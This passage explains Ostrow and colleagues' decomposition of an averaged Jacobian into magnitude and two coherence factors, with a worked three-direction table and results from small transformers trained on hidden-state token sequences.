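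To describe what survives averaging, Ostrow and colleagues follow a small change in direction $v$ through the network. Let $K_{c,\tau}v$ be its effect in context $c$, measured $\tau$ positions later. The length of the average effect is a product of three factors:

$$\|Jv\|=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}_{\text{magnitude}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}}_{\text{coherence across positions}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}}_{\text{coherence across contexts}}.$$

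Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the effect of each of three directions as one number for each of two later positions in each of two contexts.

| Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | Magnitude | Coherence across positions | Coherence across contexts | Size in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 3 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

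Only the direction with the weakest effects remains after averaging, because its effects are the same across prompts. A concept that promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others can therefore be absent from the J-lens even if it strongly affects every output.

The formula is true by definition because the denominators cancel. Its usefulness depends on whether one can predict the factors. Ostrow and colleagues tested this in two-layer transformers trained to predict tokens generated by three hidden states. They varied three settings, each meant to change one factor: how long a state persisted (magnitude), how fast it rotated through its possible values (coherence across positions), and how often a second variable reversed the meaning of the observed token (coherence across contexts). The leading directions of the average Jacobian matched the hidden states in the predicted order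 in almost every run. The results for coherence across contexts were noisier, and a state that should have had no such coherence had a fairly high value in the trained models.

They suggest that the theory also explains why the J-space accounts for only a small share of activation variance, because none of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. But they prove that directions selected by averaging can account for almost none or almost all of the variance, so the theory would fit equally well if the J-space accounted for a large share.
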